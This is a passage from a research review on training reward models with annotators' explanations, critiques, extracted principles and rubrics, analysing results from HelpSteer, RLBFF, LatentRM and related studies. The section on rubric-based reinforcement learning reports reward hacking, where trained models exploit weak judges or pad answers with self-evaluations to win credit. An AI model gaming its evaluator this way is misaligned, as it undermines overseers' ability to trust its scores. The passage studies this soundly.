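McDonnell and colleagues also tried discarding ratings whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts, which raised the accuracy of the combined ratings from 92% to 96%. This filter is closer to explained-only training, but it rejects a reason because it is unusual rather than because it is inadequate. The benefit may also be unreliable, since the same kind of filter reduced accuracy when the group tested the excerpt method again on about 25,000 judgments in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018).

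Having other workers review the excerpts worked better. In a third version of the task, one worker supplied a rating and an excerpt, and four others decided whether they agreed. The first worker was right 78% of the time. The reviewers' combined verdict corrected most of the errors and overturned no correct ratings, raising accuracy to 96%.

In one case from the pilot study, someone had searched for dogs to adopt, and the first worker marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" while quoting a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer saw the contradiction and corrected the rating. Training only on explained labels would have kept the wrong label, because it came with an excerpt. Developers may therefore gain more from reading reasons to correct labels than from only checking that a reason is present.

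These workers judged relevance, not the quality of chatbot answers. The dataset *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offers indirect evidence on answers from models that handle both images and text. Three annotators compared each pair of answers. When the researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, they avoided disagreement 75% of the time, up from 63%. Clearer instructions can therefore also improve agreement, even if researchers don't collect reasons. But some of that agreement may come from annotators ignoring smaller differences, such as a badly written sentence.

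### What annotators write

Nvidia has released several datasets in which people explain their preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe the first in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers, chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. Justifications averaged about four sentences.

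A language model then classified what the justifications discussed:

| Subject | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding of the request | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Length | 23.6% |
| Complexity or simplicity | 8.0% |
| Tone, such as friendliness, humor or persuasiveness | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user or imitation of the user's style | 1.4% |

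Wang and colleagues take the low figures for tone and agreement as a sign that annotators followed the guidelines and focused on substance. But the guidelines may also have shaped the reasons annotators gave. Annotators were instructed to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. An annotator who liked an answer's friendly tone could easily have cited its clarity instead.

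Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favored the answer they read last. If position did affect their choices, their reasons are unlikely to reveal it, as in the stocking experiment.

The comparisons also captured differences that a rating scale missed. Annotators had separately rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of pairs with the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer. A developer who kept only the ratings would lose those preferences, which annotators could explain when asked to compare the answers.

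*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger and more varied dataset, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The prompts cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Annotators for the science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for programming needed work experience in software. Annotators wrote shorter reasons in this dataset, usually one or two sentences.

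The instructions differed by subject. Programmers checked whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, while annotators working in other languages penalized answers written in the wrong language. Such instructions can turn an expert's unstated habit into something everyone can check. They can also make annotators appear to have reached the same reason independently when they were repeating the instructions.

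### Training on choices or on reasons

Wang and colleagues used the 2024 dataset to test whether reasons make a reward model more accurate. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model to choose the better of two answers. The first output only its choice. The second wrote a full justification like the annotators' before giving its choice. The third wrote only the sentence stating the preference, which sometimes included a brief reason.

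The table gives their scores on RewardBench. The overall score is the average of the four categories.

| What the model learned to write | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Statement of preference | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Full justification | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |

Training on the choices alone therefore worked better overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn why one answer is better more effectively from people's choices than from their explanations. The training method may also have made the reasons less useful. A model that learns to reproduce a whole justification is trained mostly to predict the annotator's wording, and its verdict then depends on the justification it has just written.

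But most of the difference comes from the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming questions. The training data covered general questions, so the annotators' reasons offered little guidance on checking a proof or a program. On hard chat questions, which most resembled the training data, the model trained on full justifications scored 2.2 points higher than the model trained only on choices. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people's reasons contain nothing useful.

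The small differences may also be partly luck, because for each method the researchers tried several training settings, tested several saved versions of the model, and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. The dataset was also small, with fewer than 7,000 training pairs. Using up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, so more reasons might have narrowed the gap.

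A standard reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 92.7, which makes the justifications look even worse. But that model differed in two other respects. It scored each answer separately instead of writing a verdict on both, and it used the strength of each preference. Its penalty for a label was

penalty = −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A mistake about a strong preference therefore counted three times as much as the same mistake about a slight one. Without this weighting, a standard reward model scored 91.5.

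Using the strength of preferences thus accounts for 1.2 points of the 4.6-point difference between 92.7 and 88.1, and scoring answers separately accounts for 1.5. Only the remaining 1.9 points come from replacing choices with full justifications, as measured by comparing the two models that share a format.

### The comparisons that the researchers removed

Before training any of these models, Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most. They then removed another 22% of the remaining pairs because the average preference was close to zero. Together these steps excluded about 30% of the comparisons.

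The near-ties probably included many non-attitudes. They may also have included pairs that differed mainly in rhythm or tone, and we can't tell from models trained without these pairs whether reasons would help with such judgments.

Removing the disputed tasks improved the results. The researchers' best model at that stage scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when they restored the disputed 10%, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotator's verdict instead of the three that agreed best. Filtering by agreement can therefore help even without using the annotators' reasons. However, RewardBench can't measure the drawbacks of filtering, because it mostly tests whether models can tell clearly better answers from worse ones. Keeping some of the disputed pairs might improve scores on a test of verse or tone.

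This experiment also doesn't test explained-only training. Every annotator had to write a justification, so even the model trained on choices alone learned from people who had to explain them. If that requirement made annotators more careful or changed their preferences, it affected both sets of training data.

### Turning written feedback into principles

A year later, the Nvidia group found a more successful way to use people's reasons. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) breaks written feedback down into *principles*, criteria that an answer either satisfies or doesn't. If a reviewer writes that some corrected code solves the problem but should have had comments, the feedback yields two judgments: "follows the user's requirements: yes" and "includes inline comments: no".

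The researchers started with 40,821 pairs of answers. Up to three people had written feedback on each answer, usually 50 to 250 words. A language model extracted principles from this feedback and had to cite the words that supported each one. Three volunteers later checked 126 of these extractions and, by majority vote, agreed with 88.9% of them.

The group then trained a reward model to read a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predict "yes" or "no". The reward is

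reward = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. At 50%, the reward is zero. The same answer can earn a high reward for accuracy and a low one for clarity.

The researchers compared this model with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on people's choices between the same answers. They used RM-Bench and JudgeBench, benchmarks that test whether a model can identify the better of two answers. The table also includes two versions that help explain the result.

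| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model trained on choices | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on yes-or-no verdicts about overall helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with a suitable principle for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The full method beat the Bradley–Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. But the researchers gave the full method, and not the Bradley–Terry model, a principle suited to each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the advantage shrank to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has only a few hundred questions, so a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

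The model in the second row was trained on verdicts about helpfulness that didn't depend on any stated criterion, yet it scored slightly higher than the Bradley–Terry model. Part of the full method's advantage may therefore come from judging answers one at a time or from using labels on which all three annotators agreed. A model trained on many principles and tested with one fixed principle scored 2.0 points higher than the second-row model on RM-Bench and 0.5 points lower on JudgeBench.

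A developer can legitimately choose a principle to suit the prompt. If they know that a prompt asks for code, they can have the reward model score the code's correctness. But for a poem, somebody has to decide which principle to supply. "Good rhythm" might be a reasonable choice, but, as Ryle's regress implies, the reward model would still need its own sense of what good rhythm is.

### Where the principles helped

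The gains on RM-Bench came mostly from certain kinds of question. The full method scored 85.3 on chat questions, compared with 73.6 for the Bradley–Terry model, but it scored slightly lower on mathematics (81.9 against 82.7). On the benchmark's hard cases, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, the full method scored 80.5 and the Bradley–Terry model 64.2. On the easy cases, where the better answer has the more elaborate presentation, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher (89.2 against 85.5).

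This pattern suggests that naming a principle makes a reward model less likely to be misled by presentation. It is some of the best evidence that people's stated reasons can counter a bias that their choices pass on to a model. It doesn't show that the bias came from unexplained labels in particular, since the Bradley–Terry model's training data also came from annotators who had explained their choices.

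Both benchmarks mostly test correctness, which people find relatively easy to explain. Wang and colleagues therefore built a third, PrincipleBench, which also covers clarity, relevance and repetition. The advantage was smaller there, with scores of 91.6 and 89.5. PrincipleBench includes only judgments on which three annotators agreed about a stated criterion, so it can't measure how well a model captures preferences that nobody can state.

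The selection of principles also favored widely shared reasons. The language model extracted 1.2 million principles. The researchers kept a principle only if every other annotator who reviewed the same answer had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000, or 8%. Many of these were different annotators' versions of the same point, so there were about 33,000 separate judgments.

They tested looser and stricter definitions of "similar":

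| Required similarity | Separate judgments kept | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

On these benchmarks, adding reasons with weaker support made the model less accurate, but so did making the filter too strict. A consensus filter may do more harm in creative writing. If one editor writes that a line "goes slack" and two other reviewers mention only its imagery, the filter removes the first editor's remark. Agreement alone can't show whether that remark is mistaken or comes from the only reviewer with an ear for rhythm.

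### From a better reward model to better answers

Wang and colleagues also used their principles to train Qwen3-32B, an open language model, with a slower kind of reward model that reasons through an answer before judging it. They trained another copy with the Bradley–Terry reward model. Training with the principles raised the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5.

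The principle-trained model also improved on the creative tasks in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. Its score rose from 68.6 to 71.7, while the other copy's fell to 68.4. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry that training on explicit principles will erode qualities the principles leave out, at least with this amount of training.

The result is only moderately reassuring, because language models judged the answers on these benchmarks. They might share the reward model's preferences or fail to detect that the prose had become monotonous. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of people's reasons, since only one of the two reward models could reason before judging.

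The two methods also used different amounts of human effort. The principles came from paragraphs of feedback on each answer, while the Bradley–Terry model used choices accompanied by a sentence or two. A developer with a fixed budget would need to know whether the money spent on those paragraphs could have bought enough extra choices to close the gap. The results of the earlier crowdsourcing studies conflict on this question.

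### When experts' criteria made predictions worse

In RLBFF, people wrote feedback about particular answers, but experts may find it harder to describe their standards in general. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts in language technology and the IT industry. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They later described their backgrounds, stated how they assigned scores, and explained their scores for several examples.

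The researchers tried to make an 8-billion-parameter language model reproduce each expert's scores. They used *model editing*, which changes selected parts of a model to insert new information, and also fine-tuned the model directly on each expert's scores. Every edited version used a few of the expert's scored proposals, but the accompanying description varied. The table shows how often the model predicted exactly the right score, averaged across the nine experts.

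| Information and method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No information about the expert | 16.1% |
| Editing, with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| Editing, with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing, with background, criteria and explained examples | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33.3% |

Adding the stated criteria lowered the match for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The largest fall was 13.3 percentage points and the only rise was 2.0. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' judgments depend partly on tacit knowledge that their criteria don't capture.

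That explanation would account for criteria failing to help. It accounts less well for criteria making the predictions worse, since an incomplete description should still contain some useful information. Several other explanations are possible:

- **The criteria came too late.** The experts wrote them after scoring the proposals. They may have described standards they had since adopted, or invented plausible reasons, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.
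- **The model was small.** An 8-billion-parameter model may have struggled to apply several abstract criteria to a long business proposal. A stronger model might have used the same descriptions well.
- **The editing method may not suit criteria.** Researchers mostly use model editing to change individual facts. The study tested only one editing method, and a long set of criteria may have interfered with what the model learned from the scored examples.

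The experiment did not test adding an equally long but irrelevant description. If such a description had lowered accuracy by the same amount, the content of the experts' criteria would not explain the drop. Putting the criteria in a stronger model's prompt would also help to distinguish poor criteria from a poor method of using them.

The experts' scores were also unstable. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the others moved by one point. The fine-tuned model's exact-match rate of 33.3% looks much better next to that figure. Some of what the criteria failed to predict was also probably too unstable to count as tacit preference.

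The differences between subjects fit this concern. Averaged over experts and different numbers of edits, the edited model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. A proposal usually contains evidence about whether a technology will work. To judge whether the technology is innovative, an expert has to know what else exists, and the model may not have had that knowledge. A low match can therefore reflect missing information about the world as well as an unstated standard.

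### How to test explained-only training directly

None of these studies compared training on all of a dataset's labels with training on only the explained ones. In a direct test, raters would record each choice, then either explain it or tick "I can't explain this", for the same pay. Other people would judge whether each explanation was adequate, using rules set before training began.

Suppose this produced 10,000 labels, of which 6,000 had adequate reasons. The researchers would train three reward models:

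1. One on all 10,000 labels.
2. One on the 6,000 explained labels.
3. One on 6,000 labels drawn at random from the full set.

The third model is necessary because a smaller dataset usually trains a weaker model, whatever the quality of its labels. If the second model beat the third but not the first, explained labels would be more reliable on average, but the unexplained ones would still be worth keeping. If the second beat the first, the unexplained labels would be harming training.

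The test questions would matter as much as the training sets. A loss confined to rhythm could easily go unnoticed in an overall accuracy score, as in the earlier worked example. The researchers would need to report results separately for factual answers, tone and creative writing, and to include many pairs of responses that are equally accurate and clear. They would also need pairs that differ only in padding, to check whether dropping unexplained labels reduced bias.

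People other than the original raters should provide the correct answers for this test, judging each pair carefully and returning to it later. Otherwise a reward model could score well by reproducing the original raters' mistakes. Because optimization can widen a small gap between reward models, the researchers should also train a language model with each one and ask readers to compare the outputs without knowing which model wrote them.

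Researchers could run a rough version of this experiment on existing data by sorting the justifications in the HelpSteer datasets into specific and vague ones, then testing the effect of removing the labels with vague reasons. But those annotators had to write something, so one who wrote "clearer" may have had no view at all, or may have judged the prose well without being able to say why. Telling these cases apart would require new data from annotators who were allowed to say they couldn't explain their choice.

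## Training with critiques and written criteria

A language model can write a reason for almost any preference label, even if the rater had none. Suppose a developer shows a model the two lines of verse about snow and tells it that an editor chose the first. The model might write that the first line is "more evocative", but it inferred this from the texts and the label, so its reason adds no evidence about why the editor chose that line. Even if reasoning in words makes a reward model more accurate, the raters may have been unable to explain their choices.

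Even when raters explain a choice, a model that agrees with them often gives different reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the raters' written reasons in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data into separate points. They had 19 language models judge the same pairs and list five reasons each, then counted how many of the raters' points each list covered. The best models covered only about 40%. In one example, raters preferred the second of two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, partly because the first set left out the name and exceeded a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but its reasons were the emojis and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, and it didn't check their length.

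### Adding machine-written reasons to the labels

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tested whether machine-written reasons improve preference training. They told a language model which of two answers had won and had it write a rationale. They then added a term for the rationale to the penalty in direct preference optimization (DPO):

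penalty = −ln P(the chosen answer wins) − γ × ln P(the rationale, given the prompt and the choice)

The method keeps every label and adds a term that shrinks as the model becomes more likely to produce the rationale, so the model learns to explain the choice as well as make it. The number γ sets how much the explanation counts.

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which also wrote the rationales. GPT-4o compared the Mistral model's answers with those it gave before preference training. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO leveled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. With rationales, the model reached that rate using 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%.

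The content of the rationales mattered. A model trained on rationales shuffled between pairs won fewer than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the originals, and one trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. But these results don't show that the original rationales matched anyone's real reasons, because teaching a model to produce irrelevant or backward explanations may simply damage it.

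Part of the gain may also come from correcting DPO's known tendency to make answers longer. In the Orca data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (784 characters against 978), yet the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers averaging 2,021 characters. The model trained with rationales averaged 364. In many of the rationales, qualities such as clarity and conciseness were cited as strengths, and the model learned faster from general remarks of this kind than from detailed ones.

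That may be a good way to learn what most people want from a factual answer. For verse, it could replace an editor's unstated preference with a language model's usual account of good writing. The experiment can't show whether this happens. The preferences in its other dataset, UltraFeedback, came from a language model, so they contain no human judgment that a rationale could misrepresent.

### Turning a critique into a better answer

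A model can also use a critique to revise an answer. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked people to write 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on each answer and had other people edit the answer based on that feedback. They trained one model to write such feedback and another to make the edits. When a user sends a request, a language model drafts an answer and the feedback model writes ten comments on it. The system drops any comment that calls the draft perfect and passes up to three of the rest to the edit model.

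This raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B on Arena Hard, the benchmark of difficult requests, from 62.4 to 74.8. The stronger Nemotron 70B improved from 85.0 to 87.0. The researchers then generated many drafts and comments for each request and kept the result that a reward model scored highest, which raised the Nemotron system's score to 92.7.

To test whether the critiques helped, the researchers trained a second edit model on the same edits without them. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for the model trained with critiques, though each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On the easier requests in AlpacaEval, the model without critiques did better (67.4 against 64.4). It appears that an edit model can learn a good deal from before-and-after examples alone, and that critiques matter more on hard requests.

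People compared the full system's answers with the original model's on 44 usable prompts. They judged the full system's answer better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. This is encouraging, but a 16–7 split could be due to chance.

Edits could in principle pass on tacit preferences, since an editor who can't say why a line sounds flat may still be able to rewrite it. HelpSteer3 largely ruled this out by classing an edit as bad if the editor had changed what they personally thought needed changing instead of following the feedback. The researchers then trained a reward model to score such edits below those that followed the feedback. They had some reason to distrust the bad edits, which tended to shorten the text, because deleting is easier than rewriting. But the rule also penalizes editors whose judgment was better than the feedback.

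### Writing a critique before giving a score

A *generative reward model* writes a critique and then states its verdict in words, rather than only outputting a score. Developers hope the critique will make the model check an answer's substance instead of reacting to its length or formatting.

Studies from 2025 had mixed results on whether reasoning first helps models judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and found that those that reasoned first were generally more accurate, and about 6% more consistent when the researchers introduced biases such as a change of order. For models that judge images and text, *Multi-Crit* (2025) found clear gains from reasoning at 8 billion parameters but little gain at around 30 billion. *Think Twice* (2025) found that reward models that critique first didn't consistently beat those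 that only score. According to *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning helps judges with mathematics and code, where they need to check steps, but adds little on simple factual questions and sometimes brings in irrelevant considerations.

Many such comparisons use models with different origins. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) made a fairer one in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* by training several kinds of reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 43,000 examples. Their own method, LatentRM, generates a critique and passes it to a second network, which uses the critique and the answers to give each answer a numerical score.

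The table includes the Qwen model before any preference training. Rank correlation measures how well a model ranks answers similar to those it trained on, with 1 being perfect. The other columns give accuracy on new benchmarks. PPE Correctness consists of difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward model | Rank correlation, familiar data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard cases | PPE Correctness |
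|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.673 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Critique only, before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Critique only, after training | 0.588 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Critique, then a separate score (LatentRM) | 0.712 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

On familiar data, the score-only model predicted preferences better than the critique-only model. On RM-Bench, the critique-only model did better, especially on the hard cases, where the worse answer is presented more elaborately. Combining a critique with a separate score worked best overall.

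But the untrained model with a critique already beat the trained score-only model on both new benchmarks. Much of the benefit of reasoning on those benchmarks must therefore come from abilities the Qwen model had before it saw any preferences. The score-only model also judged each answer alone, while the others saw all the candidates together. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

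LatentRM's critiques also have an unusual purpose. For each set of answers the model writes eight critiques, and each earns a reward of

ln P(the recorded ranking, given the answers and the critique)

minus the average for all eight. A critique therefore earns more if it helps the second network predict people's ranking. Nothing in this reward requires the critique to be true, or to help a person make the same judgment.

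### What models detect and what they describe

Language models can have something like tacit knowledge of their own. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well models could recognize flawed answers with how well they could point out the flaws in written critiques. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they didn't express in their critiques.

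Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. Their critiques ended with a written score for each answer. When those scores ranked the answers incorrectly, LatentRM's second network often still ranked them correctly. This suggests that the critique and the network's internal state contained information that the written score didn't reflect. However, the second network had its own training, so it may have learned something the critique writer hadn't.

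*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models' critiques with reference explanations and measures how often a correct verdict rests on reasons that miss the reference's main point. On HelpSteer3, this was true of 59.0% of correct verdicts from RRM-32B, a specialized reward model, and 40.0% of those from Qwen3-14B. For GPT-5, the rate was 20.5% without extended reasoning and 11.7% with it. More capable models therefore tend to match the reference better, though extended reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 24.9% to 29.5%.

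These rates don't measure how often models fail to put tacit knowledge into words. A critique can miss the reference's point and still identify a real flaw. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it combined several people's comments. For the study's two other benchmarks, which provided only labels, it was told which answer had won and wrote an explanation to fit. For those two, "unsound" means that a critique differed from Gemini's explanation, not from a rater's reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the critiques, which makes its own low rate of 5.6% hard to trust.

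Bad reasons may still harm training. The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the right answer about equally often (74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3). When Lai and colleagues used each to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The reward models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of their reasons. Training Qwen3-14B only to reach correct verdicts raised its rate of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right lowered the rate to 29.2%.

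### Reasoning about creative writing

The most striking result in favor of reasoning comes from WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes, and pairs whose texts differed greatly in length, so that the choice between the two texts would depend on creativity, style and emotional effect.

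Standard reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The three models that reason first averaged about 65% across the two languages, and one of them reached 81.8% in English.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8 | 51.2 |
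| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |

These models differ in more than reasoning. They started from different language models and learned from different data, and AceMath was built to judge mathematics. The standard models score each text separately, while the RM-R1 models compare the two directly. Reasoning can't explain the 25-point gap in English between the two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models, since both reason before judging. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

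Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, and those with extended reasoning did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 68.7%.

Scores for single genres ranged from 18.2% (AceMath on Chinese poetry) to 92.0% (RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English poetry). Some of this variation may reflect very small samples. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only 11 pairs and that AceMath got two of them right.

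The preferences that the benchmark tests are also partly articulable. Its annotators had eight hours of training and scored each text from 0 to 3 by written standards for its genre. For instance, a text that followed a rigid template could earn only a 1. A model that reaches the same verdict by reasoning may be applying standards the annotators could state.

Results on LitBench also weaken the case. The benchmark uses Reddit votes on stories, and voters did not have to give reasons. RM-R1-14B, from the same family as the best model in the table, predicted 65.1% of these choices correctly, while UltraRM-13B, which writes no critique, predicted 69.8%.

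### Training on a rubric instead of labels

Developers can also leave out preference labels and reward a language model for meeting written criteria. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a rubric and gives each criterion a weight. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether an answer meets each one:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

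Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for stating the correct maximum dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for using plain language. An answer that meets the first two criteria but is full of jargon earns 8 out of 10. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, as in RLHF.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, instead uses one list of general principles, a *constitution*, for every prompt. A model uses those principles to choose between responses, and its choices replace people's labels. Writing one list is much easier than writing thousands of rubrics, but a principle such as "avoid harm" takes more judgment to apply than a rubric item such as "gives the correct maximum dose".

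Training on rubrics has produced large gains on rubric-graded benchmarks in medicine and science. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B separately on 6,400 prompts from each field, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. By late in training, scores had risen from 34.6 to 53.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and from 60.7 to 79.6 on ResearchQA. These benchmarks may favor a model trained to satisfy rubrics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was only 4.3 points.

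The study didn't train on creative writing. The earlier experiment is better evidence for that area. In it, Nvidia's researchers extracted principles from people's feedback and slightly improved a model's score on creative tasks.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A language model can raise its rubric score without giving better answers, for example by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

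With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were giving full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models added long self-evaluations to their answers to convince the judge.

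Better judging didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The panel compared the model's answers to medical prompts before and after training with the stronger judge. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same three models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred its earlier answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

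The rubrics themselves suggest why. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Training made the answers longer, with more claims overall and more false ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts this pattern when a reward omits something people value.

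No people judged these answers, so the finding depends on whether the panel's overall verdicts are sound. The training rubrics were also machine-written, and experts might write better ones. But physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which have a similar though smaller imbalance, with 76% of the weight on including things.

Xia and colleagues saw the same thing in ordinary chat. As the total rubric score rose, scores on the conciseness criteria declined, and the win rate on Arena Hard fell from a peak of 70.8% to an average of 67.4% late in training. Conciseness suffered even though it is easy to put into words and some of the rubrics mentioned it, because criteria on other subjects carried more weight.

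The remedy groups the criteria into five subjects, such as factual reliability and communication style, and compares answers within each subject before averaging. This gives every subject the same influence, however many criteria it has. The win rate late in training rose to 72.5%, and the answers became shorter.

### Learning criteria from labels

Critiques from people are expensive, so researchers have tried to learn criteria from a few critiques and apply them to labels that have no critiques. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human-written critiques. It first trained a model to turn each pair into a rubric listing the points a good critique should cover. On the other 48,000 pairs, the model earned a higher reward when its rubric favored critiques that reached the recorded choice over critiques that didn't.

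The rubrics then helped to train a generative reward model. If a critique covers m of the rubric's points correctly, misses u and gets e wrong, its quality is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. The reward model receives 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a bonus proportional to q for a right one.

Li and colleagues compared this with several other ways to use the data. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for reward models built from two language models.

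| Training | Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Explained pairs only, with their critiques | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| All pairs, with learned rubrics | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The model in the second row, whose training was close to explained-only, did about as well as one trained on five times as many labels without reasons. This is some evidence for explained labels, but the 48,000 other pairs came from different datasets, and they lacked critiques because of how those datasets were made, not because raters had tried and failed to explain themselves. The researchers also didn't train a model on the 12,000 explained pairs without their critiques, so we can't tell how much the critiques contributed.

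The best results came from keeping every label. When the researchers applied the rubrics only to the 12,000 explained pairs and used the rest as plain labels, the Gemma model averaged 67.4, no better than with labels alone. Almost all of the gain therefore came from extending the criteria to the unexplained pairs. Extending them this way is risky because a rubric writer that learns from padded preferred responses could reward the padding under a reasonable-sounding criterion such as "covers more detail".

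### Keeping what the rubric leaves out

Developers can also train a language model with both a rubric and a preference-based reward model. Xia and colleagues tried several combinations on chat prompts.

| Reward used in training | Late win rate on Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.4 |
| Rubric, with equal influence for each subject | 72.5 |
| Preference reward model only | 77.1 |
| Rubric score plus preference score | 78.1 |
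| Rubric plus the part of the preference score it can't predict | 79.6 |

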